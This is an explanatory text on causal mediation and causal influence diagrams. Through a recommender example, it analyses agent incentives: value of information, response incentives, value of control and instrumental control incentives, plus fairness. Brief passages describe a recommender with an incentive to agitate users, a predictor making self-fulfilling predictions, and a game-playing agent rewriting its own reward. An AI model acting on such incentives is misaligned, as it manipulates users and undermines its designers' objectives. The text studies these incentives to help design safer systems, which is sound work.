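Some writers define the indirect effect as the total effect minus the natural direct effect, which guarantees that the parts add up. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, objects that this measures the change in mood from a different starting point, with the provocative posts already in place. That makes it hard to compare with a direct effect that starts from neutral posts. In the recommender, the indirect effect could be 0.10 or 0.30 depending on the definition, so readers have to check which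 one a reported figure uses.

If the site's designers could stop provocative posts from affecting anyone's mood, they would lose 0.30 clicks per user, slightly more than the whole gain from those posts. If they kept the neutral posts and produced the same agitation by some other means, they would gain 0.10 clicks per user, about 36% of the total effect. Pearl describes the first quantity as the part of the effect for which mediation is necessary and the second as the part for which it is sufficient. His example is a training programme that raises students' exam success rate by 46 percentage points and also leads them to do more homework. About 30% of the gain would disappear if homework did not increase, but the extra homework without the programme would produce less than 8% of the gain.

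Tyler VanderWeele's four-way decomposition lists the interaction separately. It requires a reference value for the variable in between, for which we can choose "calm". *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* includes a short interpretation of each component, which gives the following for the recommender:

| Component | Due to | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect for calm users | Neither mediation nor interaction | −0.10 |
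| Reference interaction | Interaction only | 0.08 |
| Mediated interaction | Both | 0.20 |
| Pure indirect effect | Mediation only | 0.10 |

The reference interaction arises because a fifth of users are agitated even when they see neutral posts, and provocative posts work 0.4 better on them than on calm users. If we choose "agitated" as the reference value instead, the first two components become 0.30 and −0.32, but the others stay the same.

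These complications do not arise in linear models, which social scientists relied on for most of the twentieth century. Take the equations

M = αT + noise

Y = βT + γM + noise.

Raising T by one unit has a direct effect of β on Y, whatever the value of M, and an indirect effect of αγ, so the total effect is β + αγ. Reversing the change reverses the sign of each effect, so the decomposition with the reverse indirect effect becomes ordinary addition. The pill's effects also add up, because the pill adds 4 cases per thousand whether or not a woman is pregnant.

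### Effects along chosen paths

So far, "direct" has meant "not through the user's state of mind". *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* points out that a direct effect in this sense includes every route that avoids the chosen variable, even routes through other variables. When several variables lie between the cause and the outcome, we may want to measure the effect along particular routes only.

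A path-specific effect is the effect of X on Y along only the chosen paths of the graph. Pearl defines it using a modified model, in which each variable's function takes the new values of parents whose arrows to it are on the chosen paths. For the other parents, the function takes the values they would have had with X at baseline. The path-specific effect is the total effect of X on Y in this modified model. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate the definition for influence diagrams and use it to build training objectives.

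As an example, we can add a variable for the time a user spends on the site and count clicks over a whole visit. To keep the arithmetic short, we consider a single user and leave out the noise. "Provocative" is 1 for provocative posts and 0 for neutral ones, and "Agitated" is 1 if the user is agitated and 0 if not.

Agitated = Provocative

Minutes = 10 + 5 × Provocative + 15 × Agitated

Clicks = Minutes × (1 + Agitated) ÷ 5

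The posts now affect clicks only indirectly. They keep the user on the site longer. They also agitate the user, who then stays even longer and clicks more often per minute. The user clicks twice with neutral posts and 12 times with provocative ones.

Suppose we want only the effect that runs from posts to agitation to minutes to clicks. Agitation responds to the new posts and becomes 1. The equation for minutes receives this new value, but it receives the baseline value for the posts, because the arrow from posts to minutes is not on the chosen path:

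Minutes = 10 + 5 × 0 + 15 × 1 = 25.

The equation for clicks receives the new figure for minutes and the baseline value for agitation:

Clicks = 25 × (1 + 0) ÷ 5 = 5.

The effect along this path is therefore 5 − 2 = 3 clicks. Agitation has the value 1 in one equation and 0 in the other. The same method gives the effects along the other paths:

| Path that carries the change | Minutes | Clicks | Effect |
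|---|---|---|---|
| Posts → minutes → clicks | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Posts → agitation → clicks | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Posts → agitation → minutes → clicks | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| All three | 30 | 12 | 10 |

The separate effects sum to 6, not 10, because longer visits and faster clicking multiply each other. We can make the effects sum to 10 by switching the paths on one at a time and recording how many clicks each adds, but the effect we assign to each path then depends on the order. The path through agitation and minutes adds 3 clicks if we switch it on first and 6 if we switch it on last.

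*Clarifying causal mediation analysis* gives one such sequence for two intermediate variables. The direct effect comes first (0 for this user), then everything that passes through the earlier variable (8), and then what passes through the later variable alone (2).

Natural effects are the simplest path-specific effects. In the original recommender, choosing only the arrow from posts to clicking gives the natural direct effect of −0.02. Choosing the path through the user's state of mind gives the natural indirect effect of 0.10.

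### Intervening on an edge

Setting a variable changes the input to every variable it directly affects. If we agitate the user in the last example directly and leave the posts neutral, the visit lasts 25 minutes and the user clicks 10 times, because agitation now affects both how long the user stays and how fast they click. Setting the visit to 25 minutes gives the right answer, 5 clicks, but we had to work out the 25 minutes first. In a population, we would have to set each user's visit to the length it would have had with neutral posts and the mood that provocative posts would have given them, and this length would differ between users.

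An experimenter also cannot measure that figure for each person, because nobody can show the same user both kinds of post at once. Robins and colleagues call quantities that combine two incompatible interventions on the same case "cross-world".

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, describe these effects as the results of edge interventions. An ordinary intervention sets a variable, or node, while an edge intervention sets the value that a variable passes along a particular arrow, or edge. For example, if we set the posts to "provocative" for the arrow to clicking and to "neutral" for the arrow to the user's state of mind, the click rate would be 0.32, the first term of the natural direct effect. Giving every arrow out of the posts the same value has the same effect on the other variables as an ordinary intervention on the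 posts.

Edge interventions on the posts cannot separate two paths that begin with the same arrow, such as the two that pass through agitation in the last example. To separate such paths, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen define path interventions, which set a variable's value for one whole path. Ordinary interventions are a special case of edge interventions, which are a special case of path interventions.

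It is less obvious how to carry out an edge intervention. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen recommend using the idea only where we can at least conceive of changing the part of a treatment that influences one particular consequence. For instance, if smoking damaged the heart only through nicotine, switching smokers to nicotine-free cigarettes would have the same effect on their hearts as getting them to quit, though they would still inhale smoke.

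Sometimes timing or secrecy can serve the same purpose. Robins and colleagues imagine a trial of a drug for river blindness whose participants can visit a clinic that treats the drug's side effects. People outside the trial decide for themselves whether to take the drug, and have no clinic. To measure the clinic's effect while keeping drug use as it is outside the trial, researchers would have to let people decide whether to take the drug before telling them the clinic existed.

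Pearl uses examples like these to suggest that setting the values of variables is less fundamental to causation than choosing which inputs reach which mechanisms. This would be awkward for Woodward, whose definitions rely on setting variables. Robins and colleagues offer a way to avoid the conclusion by splitting the treatment into components, each with its own variable and arrows, so that an edge intervention on the original treatment becomes an ordinary intervention on one component. Pearl had considered adding variables in this way, but thought it unnatural and unnecessary.

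The split makes clear what someone would have to build. In the recommender, suppose that a post's headline affects whether people click and only its text affects their mood. A feed with provocative headlines and neutral text would then have a click rate of 0.32. If the same words both agitate people and attract clicks, we can still calculate 0.32 from the equations, but nobody could produce that rate by dividing posts into components.

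## How does a causal influence diagram represent an agent?

So far, the recommender in our model has chosen posts by coin flip. A real recommender chooses posts to get clicks, and a causal influence diagram can represent that purpose. It is a causal graph with decision nodes for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what the agent tries to maximise, and ordinary nodes for everything else.

### From decision analysis to trained systems

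Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, which helps people choose well under uncertainty. *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (Shachter, 2013, written in the 1980s) reports that Miller, Merkofer and Howard developed them in 1976 as a computer-aided modelling tool, and that Howard and Matheson extended them in 1981. Decision-makers could read the diagrams without much mathematics, and a computer could use them to work out the best decision. Analysts could also use them to calculate how much a decision-maker would gain by learning or controlling some variable.

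In these early diagrams, the arrows between ordinary variables had to represent the probabilities correctly but did not have to show causation. In the 1990s, David Heckerman and Ross Shachter brought the diagrams closer to causal modelling. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013, first published in 1994) introduced a special class of them, called "causal influence diagrams". *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) defines cause and effect relative to a set of decisions, so the diagram has to represent causation only for the effects of those decisions. In 2002, the statistician Philip Dawid proposed diagrams in which every variable except the decisions has a function and a noise term, as in a structural causal model.

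*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the diagrams to predict the behaviour of a system trained to maximise an objective. In this new use, which Everitt and colleagues developed further in 2021, the person reading the diagram is an outsider, such as the system's designer, rather than the decision-maker. Designers often know the arrows even when they don't know the numbers, because they chose the system's inputs and objective. The 2019 paper compares the change from a causal graph to an influence diagram with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its physical workings and explaining it by its goals.

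### Decisions, utilities and policies

By convention, decisions are squares, utilities are diamonds or octagons, and ordinary variables are circles or rounded boxes. In the recommender, the posts D become a decision, the user's state of mind O is an ordinary variable, and the click U is a utility. The arrows stay the same. An arrow from a variable into a decision is an information link, which means the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. The parents of a decision are its observations.

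A structural causal influence model adds a noise term for every node and a function for every node except the decisions. The missing function is the agent's policy, the rule that turns the agent's observations into a decision. Filling it in gives an ordinary structural causal model, so everything said earlier about interventions and counterfactuals applies. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. If the diagram contains several utility nodes, the agent maximises their sum.

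The recommender in the original model observes nothing, so its policy is just the probability p of showing provocative posts. The expected number of clicks per user is

0.34 × (1 − p) + 0.62 × p = 0.34 + 0.28p.

Setting p to one half gives the coin-flip policy, which yields 0.48 clicks per user. The only optimal policy is p = 1, which yields 0.62.

Now suppose the recommender knows each user's temperament. In the original functions, a fifth of users become agitated whatever they read, half become agitated only if the posts are provocative, and the remaining 30% stay calm. We can call these users irritable, excitable and placid, and replace the noise term εᴼ with an ordinary variable T for temperament, with arrows to O and to D. Placid users click on neutral posts at a rate of 0.3 and on provocative ones at 0.2. Everyone else clicks on provocative posts at a rate of 0.8, which is better than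 neutral posts achieve. The optimal policy is therefore to show neutral posts to placid users and provocative posts to the rest, which gives

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.65.

The effect of an intervention can depend on the policy. If someone made every user placid, this recommender would show only neutral posts and the click rate would be 0.3. With a recommender that always showed provocative posts, the rate would be 0.2. Both figures assume that the intervention doesn't change the policy.

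### Why the arrows must be causal

Carey and Everitt and colleagues compare two small models. In both, the agent chooses D to be 0 or 1, and W copies D. In the first, utility is U = W + D. In the second, it is U = 2D, with no arrow from W to U. No policy can tell the two apart, but interventions on W can:

| | U = W + D | U = 2D |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses D=0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent chooses D=1 | 2 | 2 |
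| Agent chooses D=1, W set to 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent chooses D=1, W set to 0 | 1 | 2 |

If W can take a value above 1, control over W is worth one unit of utility to the agent in the first model and nothing in the second. If W could only be 0 or 1, the agent would already get the best value by choosing D=1. Losing W would still lower its utility by one unit in the first model, but not in the second.

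Both models count as causal in Heckerman and Shachter's sense, because everything that the decision affects is a descendant of the decision. That is enough for someone who only has to choose D. In *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality*, Heckerman (2013, first published in 1995) presents it as an advantage that a decision-maker need not find a causal explanation for every dependency. But someone who wants to know what the agent would gain by controlling W has to know whether W affects U.

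The same problem arises upstream of the decision. Suppose that Y and W always agree and that the agent observes W. If W copies Y, changing Y changes what the agent observes and may change its decision, but if Y copies W, changing Y has no effect on the decision. The probabilities are the same in both cases. Heckerman and Shachter's diagrams support counterfactual reasoning only about what lies downstream of a decision, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. For these reasons, Everitt and colleagues require every arrow in the diagram to be causal.

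### When an observation is worth having

A variable has value of information if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. In the recommender, the value of knowing users' temperaments is 0.65 − 0.62 = 0.03 clicks per user.

We can sometimes tell from the graph alone that an observation is worthless. The method is d-separation, a set of rules for reading off which variables carry information about each other. Information can travel along a path against the arrows as well as with them, since an effect is evidence about its cause. Whether a path is open depends on what we already know:

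- On a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, the path is open unless we know B.
- On a path A → B ← C, where two arrows collide, the path is closed unless we know B or one of its descendants.

The second rule is less intuitive. When a coin flip determines the posts, they carry no information about a user's temperament. But if we know that the user is agitated and then learn that the posts were neutral, we can conclude that the user is irritable, because neutral posts agitate only irritable users.

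Two variables are d-separated, given what we know, if every path between them is closed. They are then independent, given that knowledge, in every model with the same graph. If some path is open, they are dependent in at least one such model, and Carey notes that this is true of almost all of them.

To test whether observing X could help the agent, we draw an information link from X to the decision. X must not be a descendant of the decision, because the link would then create a cycle. We then check whether X is d-separated from the utilities that the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations. If it is, X has no value of information in any model with that graph.

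The 2019 paper illustrates the test with a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat to become fitter. The right number depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot observe. It does observe a step count from a fitness tracker, and an estimate of walking distance that the tracker computes from the step count alone. The only path from the estimate to fitness runs back through the step count. Since the system observes the step count, that path is closed and the estimate adds no useful information. The step count is useful because an open path leads from it back to physical activity and on to fitness.

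Physical activity also has value of information, even though the agent cannot observe it. Everitt and colleagues offer two ways to interpret such a result. The agent may infer the variable from something else, as this system infers activity from steps. Or, if the diagram is only an approximation, the agent may find a way to observe the variable, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards.

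The test is sound: an observation it rules out is worthless in every model with that graph. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that it is also complete when there is a single decision, meaning that it rules out every observation that the graph alone can rule out. Completeness here does not follow from the corresponding fact about d-separation. Suppose users click slightly more at weekends, by the same amount for every kind of post and state of mind. The day of the week then helps to predict clicks but not to choose posts, so it is worthless despite its open path to U. Proving completeness requires finding another model with the same graph in which the day does matter, for example because users prefer neutral posts at weekends. According to Everitt and colleagues, an attempted proof from 1999 showed only that utility depended on the observation, not that the agent could do better by using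 it.

### What an agent responds to

A policy responds to X if some intervention on X would change the decision in at least one setting of the noise. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. In the extended recommender, temperament has a response incentive because the optimal policy treats placid users differently. The day of the week has no response incentive in the weekend example, because a policy that doesn't use it can get just as many clicks.

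The agent can respond to a variable without observing it. If a bad night's sleep can make a calm user irritable, then sleep has a response incentive, even though the recommender has no data on anyone's sleep. Designers sometimes want a response incentive. For instance, an AI system with a shutdown button should respond when someone presses it.

The graphical test first removes the information links from all observations that the d-separation test shows to be worthless, then checks for a path of arrows from X to the decision. If there is no such path, X cannot have a response incentive, because some optimal policy uses only the observations that remain, and X affects none of them.

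If a path remains, a response incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues show this by constructing a model. In the simplest case, a hidden variable S is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and utility is S × D, where the agent can choose D to be −1, 0 or 1. The agent observes X × S, and X is normally 1, so the agent can always get a utility of 1 by copying what it observes. If someone sets X to 0, the agent observes 0 and learns nothing about S, so its expected utility is 0 whatever its policy. Since utility depends only on S and D, and S has not changed, the decision must have changed in at least some cases. The graph can therefore rule out a response incentive or show that one is possible, but it cannot show that one exists or how strong it would be.

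### The grade predictor

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions but doesn't want the model to treat applicants differently because of race or gender. In their hypothetical diagram, the arrows run

Race → High school → Education → Grade.

The predicted grade is the decision, and the utility is accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades. The model receives each applicant's high school and gender as inputs, but not their race. Gender has no effect except as an input to the model.

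No open path leads from gender to accuracy once we know the high school and the prediction, so we remove the link from gender to the prediction. Gender then has no path to the prediction and no response incentive. High school is a useful input because it affects education, which affects the grade. We therefore keep its link to the prediction, which leaves a path from race through high school to the prediction. Race can therefore have a response incentive even though the model never receives it as an input.

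Race has no value of information in this diagram. The model already knows the high school, and race affects grades only through the high school. If the designers remove high school from the inputs, both answers change:

| Inputs | Can race have a response incentive? | Can race have value of information? |
|---|---|---|
| High school and gender | Yes | No |
| Gender only | No | Yes |

Removing high school from the inputs prevents the model from responding to race but makes it somewhat less accurate. However, race would now be useful to the model. If another input that correlates with race were available, the model could use it as a substitute, so the designers would have to watch for such inputs.

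### Counterfactual fairness

Response incentives have a precise connection to counterfactual fairness, a criterion that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to race, for example, if each possible decision about a person would have been just as likely had their race been different, whatever their actual race and inputs.

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. Without a response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes, and such a policy is fair. Conversely, suppose that some optimal policy is fair. It may choose at random between several decisions, but the set of decisions it might make does not change with the attribute. A policy that always picks the first decision in that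 set, in some fixed order, is also optimal and does not respond to the attribute, so there is no response incentive.

Kusner and colleagues had shown only that a decision can be counterfactually unfair if the attribute is one of its ancestors. By that test, both race and gender are a concern in the grade predictor, since a badly made model could mark women down for no reason. Under the theorem, the two cases differ because only unfairness by race could make the model more accurate. For gender, the theorem guarantees only that at least one optimal policy is fair, so a particular model may still be unfair.

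Counterfactual fairness also treats every path from the attribute to the decision as unfair, which not everyone accepts. At the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, men had a higher admission rate than women because more women applied to competitive departments. Pearl argued that the university was not discriminating, because gender affected admission only through applicants' choice of department. Others have since proposed labelling each path as fair or unfair and counting only the effects along the unfair ones, using the path-specific effects described earlier.

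The 2019 paper points out that the path alone may not be enough to decide. One university might use the choice of department to fill the right number of places in each. Another might use it to keep women out, by admitting fewer people to the departments women prefer. The path from gender to admission is the same in both, but only the second university could benefit from knowing an applicant's gender. Value of information can therefore distinguish them, provided we know what each university is trying to achieve. We may not know this for an admissions office, but we usually know the objective that developers gave a machine learning system.

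### Unfairness that the predictor adds

A causal path might acceptably explain people's actual outcomes but carry a much larger effect in the predictions. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) takes the size of the average difference between groups in the predictions, ignoring its sign, and subtracts the size of the average difference in the true outcomes. If the result is positive, the predictor has introduced unfairness.

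In one example, 80% of the men who take a hiring test have a degree in maths and 20% have one in statistics. For women the proportions are reversed. Mathematicians pass the test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so men pass 50.6% of the time and women 49.4%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points. A predictor that minimises squared error gives mathematicians a 51% chance of passing and statisticians 49%, which reproduces this gap exactly. If the designers instead reward only correct yes-or-no answers, the best predictor predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It therefore predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 60 percentage points, of which the predictor has introduced 58.8.

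Ashurst and colleagues make the same comparison for path-specific effects, taking the difference between the effect on the predictions along a chosen path and the corresponding effect on the true outcomes. In the hiring example, gender affects both only through the choice of degree. Someone who regards that path as fair because people choose their own degrees could still object that it puts women at a disadvantage of 1.2 percentage points in the test and 60 in the predictions.

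A graphical test shows when the best predictors might introduce a gap. It requires a useful input that is not d-separated from the sensitive attribute. This condition is weaker than the one for a response incentive because correlation is enough, and many realistic graphs satisfy it.

Squared error can also introduce a gap when the outcomes are fair. In an invented example, two groups of equal size each have a pass rate of one half. In group A, everyone who would pass has a certain certificate, and so do half of those who would fail. In group B, half of those who would pass have the certificate, and none of those who would fail do. A predictor that receives only the certificate minimises squared error by outputting 0.75 for people who have it and 0.25 for people who don't. The average prediction is then 0.625 for group A and 0.375 for group B.

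The predictor cannot separate what the certificate reveals about ability from what it reveals about group membership. If we add the group as an input, the best predictions in group A become 2/3 with the certificate and 0 without it, and those in group B become 1 and 1/3. The average prediction is now 0.5 in both groups. Ashurst and colleagues prove that adding the sensitive attribute always removes the incentive to introduce such a gap, as long as the training objective makes it optimal to output the expected outcome. Squared error meets this condition, but rewarding only correct yes-or-no answers does not. In the hiring example, adding gender would change nothing, because a mathematician of either gender is slightly more likely to pass than to fail.

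Using a sensitive attribute may also be illegal, and it doesn't make the predictor counterfactually fair. In the certificate example, each person's prediction depends on their group by design. A designer may therefore have to choose between giving both groups accurate averages and giving each person the same prediction they would have had in the other group.

### Several decisions and several agents

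The tests above are for diagrams with one decision. In diagrams with several, an incentive at one decision can depend on the policy at the others. For example, if an agent has to enter two digits to open a combination lock, the second digit matters only if the first is right. Carey shows that the single-decision test can still rule out response incentives if we treat all the other decisions as ordinary variables.

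Value of information is harder to determine when agents forget. A complete test exists for diagrams in which the agent forgets only things that are no longer useful to it. For other diagrams, Carey gives a partial answer by identifying cases in which an observation that the known tests fail to rule out can be useful.

Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced influence diagrams for several agents in 2003, in which each agent has its own decisions and utilities. Lewis Hammond and colleagues later made the arrows in these diagrams causal, so that one can ask about interventions in a game.

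Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend the models to meet economists' needs. Their version allows limits on the agent's choices, such as a rule that consumers cannot spend more than they have. It also allows inputs with no stated probabilities, which lets modellers join small models into larger ones. In a model of a consumer who lives for two periods, for example, the first period's savings become the second period's starting balance. One can solve the second period first and use the answer to solve the first period.

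Benthall and Lujan call such a model a structural causal decision process when it repeats over time and includes a variable for how much the agent discounts the future. Its variables can also include the agent's memory, so it can represent an agent that has to choose what to remember. Standard models of agents with incomplete information instead assume that the agent draws the right conclusions from everything it has observed.

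## When would an agent gain by influencing a variable?

Provocative posts get the recommender more clicks, partly by agitating users. The value of control, which decision analysts have used for decades, is how many more clicks the recommender would get if it could set users' moods directly. The instrumental control incentive is based on how many of its current clicks depend on its influence over their moods. Researchers developed this second concept in 2020 and 2021 because the value of control ignores what an agent is able to do.

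### The value of control

In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2016, first published in 2010) define the value of control as the most a decision-maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain variable in the best possible way. The wizard changes only that variable and whatever depends on it. A less careful helper might change other things too, as in their example of a monkey's paw that grants a wish for wealth but also affects the safety of the wisher's family.

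*Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams* (2013) describes a simple way to calculate the value of control. We turn the variable into a second decision, then subtract the agent's highest expected utility without control from its highest expected utility with it. If the recommender could choose both the posts and the user's mood, its four options would have click rates of 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. It would agitate every user and show provocative posts, for 0.8 clicks per user. Without control over mood, the best it can do is 0.62, so the value of control is 0.18.

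Control can mean more than fixing a variable at one value. Suppose the recommender cannot see users' temperaments but has their answers to a personality questionnaire, which they fill in so carelessly that the answers are useless. Fixing everyone's answer at "placid" would gain it nothing. Making the answers accurate would let it show neutral posts to placid users, and would raise its clicks from 0.62 to 0.65 per user. The formal definition that Everitt and colleagues gave in 2021 therefore lets the agent replace the variable's whole function. X has positive value of control if

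max over π and g of E_π[U_g] > max over π of E_π[U],

where π is a policy and g is a new function for X that may use the same inputs as the old one. In words, the agent could get a higher expected utility by choosing both its policy and how X works than by choosing its policy alone.

The graphical test for value of control starts, like the test for response incentives, by removing the information links from observations that d-separation shows to be worthless. X can then have value of control if and only if a path of arrows leads from X to a utility node. In an example from Everitt, Fox and colleagues, Mr Jones decides whether to water his lawn after reading the weather forecast and noticing whether his newspaper has arrived. He would gain from controlling the weather, which affects the grass, or from making the forecast more accurate. The newspaper can affect the grass only through his decision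 and carries no useful information, so removing its link leaves no path from it to his utility.

The test never wrongly rules out value of control. Whatever new function we give X, some optimal policy does not depend on the worthless observations. If no path from X to utility remains, X cannot affect utility under that policy, so the agent could do just as well without the new function.

We can show that a path makes value of control possible by constructing a model for each kind of path. If the path avoids the decision, let X normally be 0 and let each later variable on the path copy the one before it. Setting X to 1 then adds 1 to the agent's utility. If the path goes through the decision, we can reuse the earlier model in which the agent observes X × S and its utility is S × D. X is normally 0, so the agent learns nothing about S and has an expected utility of 0. Setting X to 1 lets the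 agent observe S and raises its expected utility to 1.

An agent may gain from observing a variable but not from controlling it, because influence travels only along the arrows in a causal diagram, while information can also travel against them. In the 2019 fitness example from Everitt and colleagues, dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise. A system that recommends calories could gain from knowing whether someone's clothes are dirty, but dirtying the clothes would not make that person fitter.

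### Adding the agent's means of influence

The 2019 paper used the term "intervention incentive" for any variable with positive value of control. In 2020, Carey and colleagues objected that, under this definition, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it could not cause it. The definition also gives the recommender an intervention incentive on users' temperaments. Given those temperaments, the recommender gets 0.65 clicks per user and would get 0.80 if it could make everyone excitable, but its posts have no effect on temperament.

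Everitt and colleagues had anticipated this objection in their 2019 paper. They avoided the term "control incentive", which they thought should apply only to variables the agent can influence within the model. They kept the broader concept because the model may leave out something the agent can do. For example, a certain sequence of button presses makes Super Mario World run arbitrary code, so an agent playing the game could in principle rewrite its own reward. A variable with a high value of control may therefore need protection even when the diagram shows no way for the agent to reach it.

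To predict what an agent will do with the influence it has, we need a definition that includes the decision. Let X_d be the value X would have if the agent chose d, and let U(X_d) be the agent's utility if X had that value while the decision itself stayed as the policy made it. Let c stand for what the agent observes. In the 2020 paper, X has a control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there are some observations c that can occur and some alternative decision d such that

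E[U(X_d) | c] ≠ E[U | c].

We take an agent following an optimal policy and keep its decision fixed, but give X the value it would have had under a different decision. There is a control incentive on X if this changes the agent's expected utility.

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues renamed this the instrumental control incentive, because controlling X is a means of getting utility. They also defined it for particular observations c, for which the inequality must hold under every optimal policy. Their definition does not specify which decision d is, whereas the 2020 version states that some alternative d must exist. The 2021 definition only works if it also means "some d", because the two sides are equal when d is the decision the agent was going to make anyway, so the inequality cannot hold for every d.

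The only optimal policy for the recommender that observes nothing is to always show provocative posts, which earns 0.62 clicks per user. The alternative is to show neutral posts. As we saw earlier, the click rate would be 0.32 if users saw provocative posts but had the moods that neutral posts would have given them. This differs from 0.62, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on mood.

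Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this more intuitively by supposing that the agent makes its decision twice. One copy of the decision influences the world only through X, and the other influences it in every other way. X has an instrumental control incentive if the first copy affects the agent's utility. With the second copy set to provocative posts, switching the first from neutral to provocative raises the click rate from 0.32 to 0.62.

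The difference of −0.30 is a natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through mood, and an instrumental control incentive requires such an effect to be non-zero under every optimal policy. Because the baseline is the optimal choice, provocative posts, we get −0.30, the reverse indirect effect from earlier, rather than the 0.10 we found by starting from neutral posts. The choice of baseline can determine whether there is an incentive. If users clicked on provocative posts at a rate of 0.62 whatever their mood, the recommender would have no instrumental control incentive on mood, even though agitation would still increase clicks on neutral posts.

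If the agent observes something before it decides, the incentive can depend on what it observes. The recommender that knows users' temperaments shows neutral posts to placid users and provocative posts to everyone else:

| Temperament | Share of users | Optimal posts | Click rate | Click rate with the mood that the other posts would produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irritable | 0.2 | Provocative | 0.8 | 0.8 |
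| Excitable | 0.5 | Provocative | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Placid | 0.3 | Neutral | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent has this incentive only with excitable users, because nobody else's mood depends on the posts. Half of all users are excitable, so the average loss is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, as before.

An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable even when its influence on that variable leaves it worse off, because the definition requires only that the two sides differ, in either direction. Suppose that calm users clicked on provocative posts at a rate of 0.8 and agitated users at 0.6. Provocative posts would still be the best choice, with a click rate of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66. If they left users' moods as neutral posts would, the rate would be 0.76. The recommender therefore gets fewer clicks by agitating users, but it still has an instrumental control incentive on mood. Whether an agent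 intends its influence is a separate question with its own definitions.

Because the inequality must hold for every optimal policy, the definition is also sensitive to ties. Suppose the recommender could also show puzzles, which users click on at a rate of 0.62 in any mood. Showing everyone puzzles would then be optimal too, and since that policy doesn't rely on anyone's mood, the incentive would disappear. If the click rate for puzzles fell to 0.61, the incentive would return at its full size of 0.30.

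### Testing for the incentive on a graph

An instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if the graph has a path of arrows from the decision through X to a utility node. In the recommender, mood meets this condition because it lies on the path from posts to mood to clicks. Clicks also meet it, since they are at the end of that path. Temperament does not, because no arrow leads from the posts to temperament.

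The test can reveal less obvious problems. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues considered a system that answers questions about the future and gets a reward when its answers prove correct. People act on these answers. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may withdraw their money and cause the bankruptcy. The state of the world therefore lies on a path from the system's answer to its reward, so the system may have an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. Designers can remove the incentive by breaking the path, which several training methods try to do.

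Both directions of the test have simple proofs. First, suppose that no path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Then either the decision has no path to X or X has no path to any utility node. If the decision has no path to X, X would have the same value under any decision, so replacing X with X_d changes nothing. If X has no path to a utility node, changing X doesn't affect utility. In both cases, the replacement leaves the agent's utility unchanged for every setting of the noise, so it leaves expected utility unchanged too. This holds for every policy, optimal or not.

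Now suppose there is such a path. We need one model with this graph in which X has an instrumental control incentive. Let every variable on the path be 0 or 1, let each one after the decision copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. The agent's utility then equals its decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If we keep that decision but give X the value it would have had under the decision 0, X becomes 0, the variables after it copy this value, and utility falls to 0. Because this change to X changes the utility, X has an instrumental control incentive.

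We don't need to remove any information links before applying this test, because those links lead into the decision, and a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it in a graph without cycles. For the same reason, every variable that passes this test also passes the test for value of control.

In a particular model, however, a variable can have an instrumental control incentive without any value of control. If provocative posts agitated every user, the recommender would already earn 0.80 clicks per user, and direct control of users' moods could not improve on that. But if users' moods stayed as they are under neutral posts, the click rate would fall from 0.80 to 0.32. The two concepts differ because value of control measures what the agent would gain from better means of influence, while the instrumental control incentive concerns what its existing influence contributes.

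### What the graph leaves open

If the graph is right and has no path through X, we can rule out an instrumental control incentive on X. A path through X shows only that some model with that graph has the incentive. The actual system may not have it, because one of the influences along the path may be zero or effects may cancel out.

The influence may also be redundant. Suppose a shop can send a customer an offer by both email and text message, and the customer buys if either one arrives. The best policy is to send the offer. If only the email failed to arrive, the customer would still buy because of the text. The email therefore has no instrumental control incentive, and neither does the text, although both lie on paths from the decision to the sale. Carey solves this problem by defining the incentive for sets of variables as well as single ones. The email and the text have an instrumental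 control incentive as a pair, because the shop loses the sale if neither arrives.

Exact redundancy of this kind may be rare. Variables with an open path between them are dependent in almost all models, and in 2019 Everitt and colleagues suggested that a similar result probably holds for incentives. But the incentive may be very small. If one text in a thousand failed to arrive, the email would have an instrumental control incentive worth 0.001 of a sale. The diagram would be the same if the text never arrived and every sale depended on the email.

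The graphical tests therefore can't show which of an agent's incentives are strongest. If we know the functions, we can calculate how much utility depends on the agent's influence over each variable, as with the 0.30 for mood. Everitt, Fox and colleagues leave the question of how to measure an agent's degree of influence to future work.

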